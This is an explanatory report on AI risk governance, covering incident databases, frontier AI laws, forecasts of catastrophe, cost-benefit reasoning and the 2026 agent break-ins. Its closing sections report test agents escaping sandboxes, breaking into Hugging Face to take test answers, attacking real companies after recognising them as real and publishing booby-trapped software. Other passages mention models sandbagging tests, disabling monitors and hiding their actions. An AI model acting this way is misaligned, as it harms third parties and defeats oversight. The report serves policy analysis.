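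Evidence from Africa supports the same conclusion. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and official statements from 2023 to 2026, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI mainly as a route to development. When they discussed safety, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks, but almost none of the governments had mechanisms for longer-term risks. Governments probably also promised more in their strategies than officials can deliver.

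### Why incident counts are a poor guide

Governments can't respond to incidents they never hear about, and public databases are a weak substitute for official reports. The best-known count comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the World Internet Conference, the OECD's monitor held about 2,700 records of AI incidents and hazards for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025, a rise of 70%. The first eight months of 2026 already had more than 4,600, as many as in all of 2025.

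These figures measure media reports. Software collects news articles, classifies them and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The count misses harms that no journalist reports, such as a mother losing bail money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. The monitor also includes hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't.

The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, relies more on human judgement. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies and which articles cover the same incident. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 of its incidents for 2024, less than a tenth of the OECD's total that year, which shows how much the number depends on the method. The smaller database is more useful for learning how a particular failure happened, and the OECD's is better for tracking how much attention AI harms receive. Neither includes the rate of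 failures per million uses, which a regulator would most want.

### The laws in force for frontier AI

| Law | What it obliges developers to do | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
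| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
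| South Korea's AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of very large models and prepare for incidents | The Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China's rules on generative AI, since 2023 | Assess and register public services that could influence opinion, and label AI-made content | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Depends on the law behind each rule |

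The two American laws and the South Korean duties in the table apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that. South Korea's law also regulates high-impact uses of AI and requires companies to disclose or label generative AI, however much computing the model took.

The EU has the strongest powers, but its AI Office is small for the job. The office has reported having more than 125 staff, many of whom fund research or promote the use of AI instead of supervising models. A leading developer employs thousands. California didn't create a new regulator. Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office doesn't have to publish its first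 annual summary until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how well this works.

South Korea's fine is too small to influence a company that spends billions on a model, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Pressure to comply will have to come mostly from publicity and the ministry's orders.

China's binding rules deal mainly with what the public sees. Officials issued guidance on agents in May 2026 and a national safety framework in September with a separate section on agent risks, but the framework is voluntary. Neither Britain nor the American federal government has an equivalent law. Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, and the American federal standards centre is working on voluntary standards for agents.

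### A second judgement, from the UN

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report that was at least as critical. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Developers also set the thresholds at which they restrict a model, and outsiders don't check those thresholds in any standard way. Aircraft makers and drug companies, by contrast, must satisfy independent assessors.

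The panel thought most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. It cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance. Dozens of governance instruments exist, from company policies to national laws, but the panel found little evidence about whether they work.

This agreement is worth something, because the World Internet Conference checked official documents while the UN panel reviewed research. But the panel's view is not wholly independent of earlier work, since its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the panel cites for its point about developers and their tests. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments'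 ability to adapt.

### Adapting society instead of restricting AI

Governments developed most of their capacity to manage AI risks in response to fraud, discrimination, privacy violations and cyberattacks. Whether that capacity would also help against loss of control over AI depends on where in the chain of events it acts.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI leads to harm in five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Governments can act on the first two steps by limiting what companies build or release. "Adaptation" means acting on the last three, taking the technology and its spread as given.

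Adaptation to a risk such as voice-cloning fraud takes three forms. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier, for example by prosecuting scammers. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, as when a bank delays a suspicious transfer or a family agrees on a password. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as Britain's refund rule does.

Bernardi and colleagues wanted more adaptation because restrictions on developers get harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. No government could easily supervise every organisation that can afford to train a model as capable as last year's best. Restrictions also block good uses, since a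 filter that stops a terrorist from learning virology may also stop a medical student.

They applied the same three forms to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better.

- **Avoidance:** Regulators could keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines.
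- **Defence:** Laws could require human approval and audits of important decisions, and protect employees who report problems.
- **Remedy:** An agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, somewhat as competition authorities undo decisions that hurt consumers.

They offered these as illustrations and didn't claim that the measures would work. But this risk does overlap with present harms. An official who learns to audit hiring software, and to insist that a person can overturn its decisions, could use the same skills on software that allocates a ministry's budget. Institutions would have years to notice the problem and would know which organisation to inspect.

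Adaptation is much less suited to a sudden loss of control, because the danger can arise before release. It starts once people outside the company have access to a system, and the usual way to give it more time is to release the model in stages. An agent that escapes from its developer's own computers skips those stages. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in some cases of lost control "there need not be a 'user'", so there may be nobody to deter or prosecute.

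This has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. That failure has ordinary remedies. The panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

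### Testing

Tokson and colleagues argued that regulators needn't choose between present and future risks, largely because testing for both can be shared. They are partly right, because a government laboratory that tests models for help with hacking or fraud needs skilled staff, computers, secure rooms and agreements with developers, and it would need all of these to test for loss of control.

Testers can check whether a chatbot will help a fraudster by posing as fraudsters and trying thousands of requests. A usable phishing email shows that it will. To find out whether an agent would resist shutdown, however, they need to know how it would behave when it detected no sign of a test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that models may recognise tests and could deliberately perform worse on them, which would make a good result much less reassuring.

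Researchers are trying to solve this by reading a model's written reasoning or examining its internal activity for signs of dishonesty. The second method works only if the developer gives outsiders deeper access than they usually get. In 2024 Britain's institute had trouble getting any access to frontier models before release. Testing dangerous agents can also cause the accident the tests are meant to prevent, as OpenAI discovered, so the laboratory needs supervision too.

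### Incident reporting

In principle, reporting systems carry over from near-term to long-term risks better than testing does. The same form can record which system was involved, what it did and how serious the harm was, whether the case concerns a deepfake or an escaped agent. Reports of near misses are especially valuable for rare disasters because they provide lessons before a disaster happens. Aviation safety improved partly because pilots report close calls that hurt nobody.

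Incidents that bear on loss of control are hard for states to discover. Victims of fraud can complain to the police, and a woman whose picture appears on a website can send in the link. But if an AI agent disables a monitor inside a company's data centre, only the company may know, and if the agent hides its actions, perhaps nobody will. A database built from news articles will therefore miss many of the most important incidents. A legal duty to report helps when a company knows about an incident and would rather keep quiet, but not when the company hasn't noticed it.

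SB 53's definitions could also leave some incidents unreported. The law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and its separate category for models that deceive their developers is also narrow. If a break-in during a hacking evaluation injures nobody, it could fall outside both categories. A legislator could fix that by requiring reports whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, even if nobody is hurt.

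### Liability

The threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful about harms they can afford to pay for. It worked fairly well on Character.AI, which restricted children's use after families sued. The EU is extending this pressure through a revised directive, which will apply its strict rules on defective products to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A model that a company has never offered to anyone isn't on the market, so these rules also leave a gap before release.

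Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost to society is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the danger would therefore benefit society but lose money for shareholders. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover a loss on that scale. If people permanently lost control, there might also be no working courts to enforce liability.

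Courts also need to know who is responsible for a harm. Only about a quarter of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for dividing responsibility among developers, providers, businesses that deploy AI, users and regulators. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and fears that policies based on the definition will leave them out too. The panel does attribute some harms to design and deployment decisions elsewhere in its report, so "erases" is too strong. But the warning is useful for loss of control, because an account of an agent's escape can easily omit whoever gave it network access.

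### Emergency response

During the PHP emergency, officials took services offline, warned operators and worked with companies that could protect many customers at once. The same skills would help contain an AI agent spreading through ordinary software flaws. Backups and spare systems help whatever causes an outage. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer from both criminals and runaway agents.

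But a software flaw doesn't change in response to what officials do, whereas a capable AI agent might read the public warning, move to another country's servers and imitate normal traffic. The response would have to be fast and international, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and exercises. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries rehearsed their response to a major disease outbreak. The World Internet Conference suggests it as a model for AI.

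An emergency exercise would quickly expose practical gaps, such as uncertainty over who may order a private data centre to disconnect at night and whether staff there would recognise the official who called. It might also show that hospitals or banks had come to depend on the system that officials wanted to switch off. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment and keep ways for people to take over, undo changes and shut the system down. Officials can't add these controls during an emergency, and a rule that applies only from deployment would come too late to require them if the system is still inside its developer's laboratory.

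## How to weigh a risk that has no track record

A finance ministry that pays for emergency exercises or shutdown controls will want to know how much harm they are likely to prevent. Officials can estimate this fairly well for fraud. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, more than twice the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If a new check on bank transfers prevented 5% of those losses, it would save about $1 billion a year, and a bank could test it on some customers first. The figures are imperfect because many victims never report the crime and nobody knows how much of it involved AI. But officials who misjudge the benefit will probably find out within a year or two.

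We have nothing similar to count for loss of control. It has never happened on a catastrophic scale, but that is weak evidence that it won't, as with biological attacks. The evidence is especially weak because the systems people fear are more capable than any that exist.

Counting similar events doesn't help much either, because people disagree about which events are similar. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a tiny risk, but many species have died out after a more capable one arrived, usually ours, which suggests a larger risk.

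People therefore have to infer the risk from arguments, laboratory tests and expert judgement. The argument for loss of control has four premises: growing capability, training that rewards the wrong thing, resistance to correction, and permanent failure. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, gets a 41% chance of catastrophe. At 50% each the answer is 6%, and at 30% it is less than 1%. Fairly ordinary differences of opinion about each premise can therefore change the result fifty-fold. Multiplying these probabilities also leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe.

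Laboratory tests can make a step in a takeover scenario more or less believable. If AI agents often disable their monitor in a simulated company, it becomes more plausible that AI systems would resist correction. But the share of test runs in which this happens does not measure the probability of a takeover.

### What experts estimate

The best-known survey of experts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now mostly of historical interest. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The researchers imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

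Newspapers reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a reading that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised. The survey's other results are good reasons to treat that figure with caution. Half of the respondents estimated the year by which human-level machines would have a given chance of existing, and the other half estimated the chance that they would exist by a given year. The first group's answers implied even odds within 17 years, and the second group's implied even odds within 34. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. If wording can shift forecasts this much on a subject the respondents work on, the 5% for extinction could easily be several times too high or too low.

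The survey is better evidence that concern is widespread. About 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Thousands of AI Authors* included a more direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was again 5%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was about 50% among a Harvard University audience that answered almost the same question before the event. Two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

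More recent surveys differ in what they count as a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who read each other's reasons and revised their estimates over three rounds. They thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. For AI that pursues the wrong goals, the average estimate was about 17%, or 9% with cost-effective precautions. But a catastrophe in this study could mean $100 billion of damage, which a very bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone.

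In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold for harm. It asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

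| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI's mathematical results since that survey have made the slow scenario harder to believe, though robots still lag behind people at many physical tasks. The panel's numbers also need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier survey whose critics noticed that the institute had presented predictions about other people's later judgements as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected its report.

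### A tournament between two kinds of forecaster

Between June and October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range questions, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to think carefully, but also to guess the consensus.

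| Event caused by AI | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed about more than AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. This may be because people who already worry about catastrophes are more likely to study them, or because superforecasters rely too much on the past, which is usually a reliable guide for questions about next year.

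The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

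The AI experts therefore did better on AI, but they may not be better forecasters in general. Specialists also expected faster progress in clean energy than superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

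The participants with the most accurate short-range forecasts were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the others, so the institute could not use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, as it had hoped to do. The AI experts' record is a reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress somewhat more seriously. It supports their views on whether that progress will kill people much less, because the questions that tested them were mostly about exams.

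### What the two sides disagree about

In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of this dispute. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which sets out to find where such people disagree, points out that months of structured discussion produced little convergence.

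They used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of interviews, mostly with scientists and technologists. The models split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions or values. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones in more than 9,000 pairs. Where the conclusions conflicted, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if the two speakers settled something else.

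About 40% of the roots were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, 11% concerned values, and the rest concerned definitions. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects gradual improvement, with plenty of well-behaved systems to counter the bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

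The pattern varied across AI risks. Forecasts made up almost half of the roots in arguments about jobs. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be genuine.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, and two human reviewers found no invented content in the 200 arguments they checked. This check covered how well the models had extracted the arguments, but not how they had classified the disagreements.

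If the finding is right, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute over existential risk. But the most useful evidence would show whether people can recover from a serious failure of highly capable AI, and nobody can safely test that. Values may also matter more for decisions than for estimates. Two people can agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about whether a company may impose it on everyone else.

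### What removing a tenth of the risk is worth

When American agencies decide whether to rebuild a dangerous junction or clean up the air, they value preventing one death at around $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, not the sum for which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

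The same method gives a value for a measure that reduces the risk of extinction from AI:

$$\text{value per person} = \text{risk} \times \text{share of the risk removed} \times \$10\text{ million}$$

Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk.

| Risk without the measure | Value per person | Value for 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
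| 10% | $100,000 | $34 trillion |

The last row is more than the American economy produces in a year, so it can't be realistic. The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and people couldn't keep paying at that rate for a large one. The first two rows are more useful, but they still differ tenfold. The tournament's estimates of extinction by 2050 differ even more. The superforecasters' 0.03% makes the measure worth $300 a person, and the AI experts' 1.1% makes it worth $11,000.

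The economist Charles Jones develops this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits the comparison is limited, partly because nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People could also see the pandemic's deaths in the daily news.

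Jones then models a society that chooses between consumption and safety. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. People's remaining lives are worth about 120 times their annual consumption by then. It makes sense to start spending if

$$0.5 \times 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 120 = 3$$

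is greater than 1. The five numbers are the effect of spending a year's output, the number of years, the share of the risk that money can remove, the risk and the value of life. Roughly speaking, the first dollar buys $3 worth of safety. Later dollars buy less, so at some point society should stop. If the risk is only 0.1%, the first dollar buys 30 cents' worth and the best amount to spend is nothing.

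| Assumption | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main case, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The next generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best amount was 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. In each simulation, the government knows the true values, so the average isn't quite the best amount for a government that is uncertain about them.

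One per cent of American output is about $290 billion, roughly 160 times what funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Counting companies' own spending would narrow the gap, but it would still be enormous. The calculation is a strong argument that a 1% risk deserves far more money than it gets, as long as the money would reduce the risk. But it doesn't establish that the risk is 1%, and the assumption that spending would remove half of the removable risk is a guess. Nobody has been able to measure either number, and the answer depends on them at least as much as on the value of a life, which economists have studied for decades.

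A more practical approach is to ask how high the risk would have to be for a particular measure to be worthwhile. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk and costs $2,000 a person breaks even at a risk of 0.2%. The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 is well below that and the AI experts' is well above it, so the two groups should disagree about the measure. If it cost $10 a person, it would break even at 0.001%, and both groups should support it. If it cost $10 but removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even point would be 0.1%, and they should disagree again. For cheap measures, then, evidence about how well they work may be more useful than another survey about extinction.

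### Expected value and very small probabilities

Jones's method relies on expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. By this measure, a certain loss of 80 lives is as bad as a 1% chance of losing 8,000. This works well for an insurer with thousands of customers, because losses on some are mostly offset by gains on others. The average is less reassuring for humanity, which gets only one try.

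The best-known objection concerns tiny probabilities. In a thought experiment that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives with magic tomorrow. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, multiplication gives 1,000 expected lives saved, so you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can promise more. Critics fear that warnings about AI work the same way, with stakes so large that no amount of doubt could justify ignoring them.

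That criticism applies mainly to calculations that count all the people who might live in the future. If only the eight billion people alive now count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths. At $10 million per death, removing that risk would be worth $80 million, a modest sum for the whole world. Shulman and Thornley argue that this ordinary analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. An argument that relies on future generations could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and they don't think a democratic government can use it as a guide.

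The estimates for AI also aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 260. A particular safety rule might reduce that chance by only one in a million, but a thousand such rules could together remove a quarter of the risk. Some people would ignore any probability that small, and a government that did so while judging each rule separately would adopt none of them.

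### Precaution and keeping options open

A precautionary rule avoids some of this arithmetic. Its mild form, which governments endorsed for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough and how much to spend.

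Stricter versions of the precautionary principle prohibit an activity until somebody shows it is safe. They suit cases where the activity is optional and the harm is permanent. But stopping an activity can also be dangerous, as when Germany closed nuclear reactors and burned more coal. If either building advanced AI or not building it could lead to disaster, a rule against any possible disaster would forbid both.

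A threshold can make precaution more workable. MIT notes that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. Nobody then needs to know whether the chance is 15% or 30%. But when an estimate is near the threshold, a small change in it can reverse the decision. The experts' estimate for misaligned AI with cost-effective precautions was 9%, and slightly different wording might have raised it above 10%.

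Another approach is to favour reversible choices. Suppose a government plans to let an AI system run its benefit payments. Keeping the experienced staff for another year would cost $10 million. If the system has a 2% chance of failing, and rebuilding the service without them would cost an extra $1 billion, dismissing them has an expected cost of $20 million. Keeping them is better, even though they will probably have nothing to do. If they could prevent only half of the extra cost, the two choices would be equally good.

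This reasoning suits loss of control well, because loss of control is so bad mainly because it would be permanent. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if its harms are irreversible. But waiting postpones the technology's benefits, and it is only useful if people learn something or prepare in the meantime. Waiting can also close off options. For example, a government that puts off hiring AI experts for five years may no longer be able to supervise the technology.

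Expected value is probably the best starting point when estimates of the risk are reasonably good. When they differ by a factor of 30 or more, it makes more sense to start with reversible measures that look worthwhile even on the low estimates. Drastic measures need a better case, because they are worthwhile only if the higher estimates are roughly right.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late, is a new version of an older problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that point nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1900,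 but had little idea that they would cause smog and sprawl. By 1960 the damage was plain, but cars were hard to restrict because people had built their homes, shops and jobs around driving.

In Collingridge's dilemma, late control is expensive, which describes fraud well enough. With loss of control over AI, it might be impossible.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which is good advice for regulators as well as engineers. Legislators can give an early rule an expiry date, so it lapses unless they renew it. They can get better evidence, for instance by requiring companies to report escapes from test environments. They can also agree in advance on what would trigger stricter rules. A law might require a developer to suspend a model if one of its agents copied itself to an outside server and evaded removal for a day.

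Triggers work only if a clear sign appears before the disaster and governments respond to it. Some forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel made the same assumption. They doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their low estimates therefore depend on governments acting, and would be too low if governments used them as a reason to do nothing.

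## Whether warnings lead to action

Those forecasters expected a small disaster to frighten governments into preventing a big one. An incident that shows a danger clearly while causing limited damage is often called a "warning shot". People argued for years about whether one would change anything, with little evidence on either side. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and governments had to decide how to respond.

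### Smoke but no alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, predicted that no event would ever convince everyone at once that AI as capable as people was close. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time. When students sat in threes, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so each student glanced at the others, who were also trying to look calm.

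A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people act on it more readily because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought that there would never be such an alarm for AI, because people could explain away each new sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Even leading experts can miss what is coming. Yudkowsky's example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

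One reader replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, governments and companies could choose an alarm in advance and practise responding to it.

Others expected a visible failure to prompt action. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts were waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. Matthew Barnett made a milder prediction, that rules would tighten as AI grew more capable. These views conflict less with Yudkowsky's than they seem to, because he was writing about signs that advanced AI is near, whereas a break-in is a harm that has already happened. It could persuade governments to act even if experts never agreed on when advanced AI would arrive.

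### A lasting reform and a neglected stockpile

Disasters sometimes bring lasting reform. A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. Few of the babies were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve the drug without better evidence. American newspapers published her story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a much stricter drug law that October.

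The law required companies to prove in proper trials that a new drug worked, and the agency had to approve the drug before anyone could sell it. Previously, a company could start selling if the agency didn't object in time. Congress moved quickly partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready, although it was in trouble until the scandal. It also helped that the agency that would enforce the law already existed.

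Preparation for pandemics has been much less durable. In 2006, concerned about bird flu, California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, had the state spend more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and about 50 million protective masks. Five years later, the state was short of money and his successor's administration stopped paying for the upkeep, saving less than $6 million a year. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the mobile hospitals were no longer available and millions of the remaining masks had expired.

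California's officials still considered pandemics dangerous, but the stockpile needed new money every year and looked like a waste in most years. The drug law lasted because companies have to run trials of new drugs at their own expense, whether or not legislators still remember thalidomide. A permanent legal duty on AI developers is therefore more likely to survive a few years without an incident than a task force with an annual budget.

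### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability.

The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its database. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's staff and their AI tools detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the strange activity. OpenAI later found that the models had also entered four accounts on other services. It shut down the prototype, which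 it had never planned to release.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each of the three incidents, staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Three versions of Claude then behaved differently.

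- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published booby-trapped software on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake.
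- **A research model** broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These cases were not equally alarming. ABC News reported in August that only OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In the other cases reported by then, the developers or their partners had given the models internet access, sometimes by accident.

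### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI acted before any government did. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

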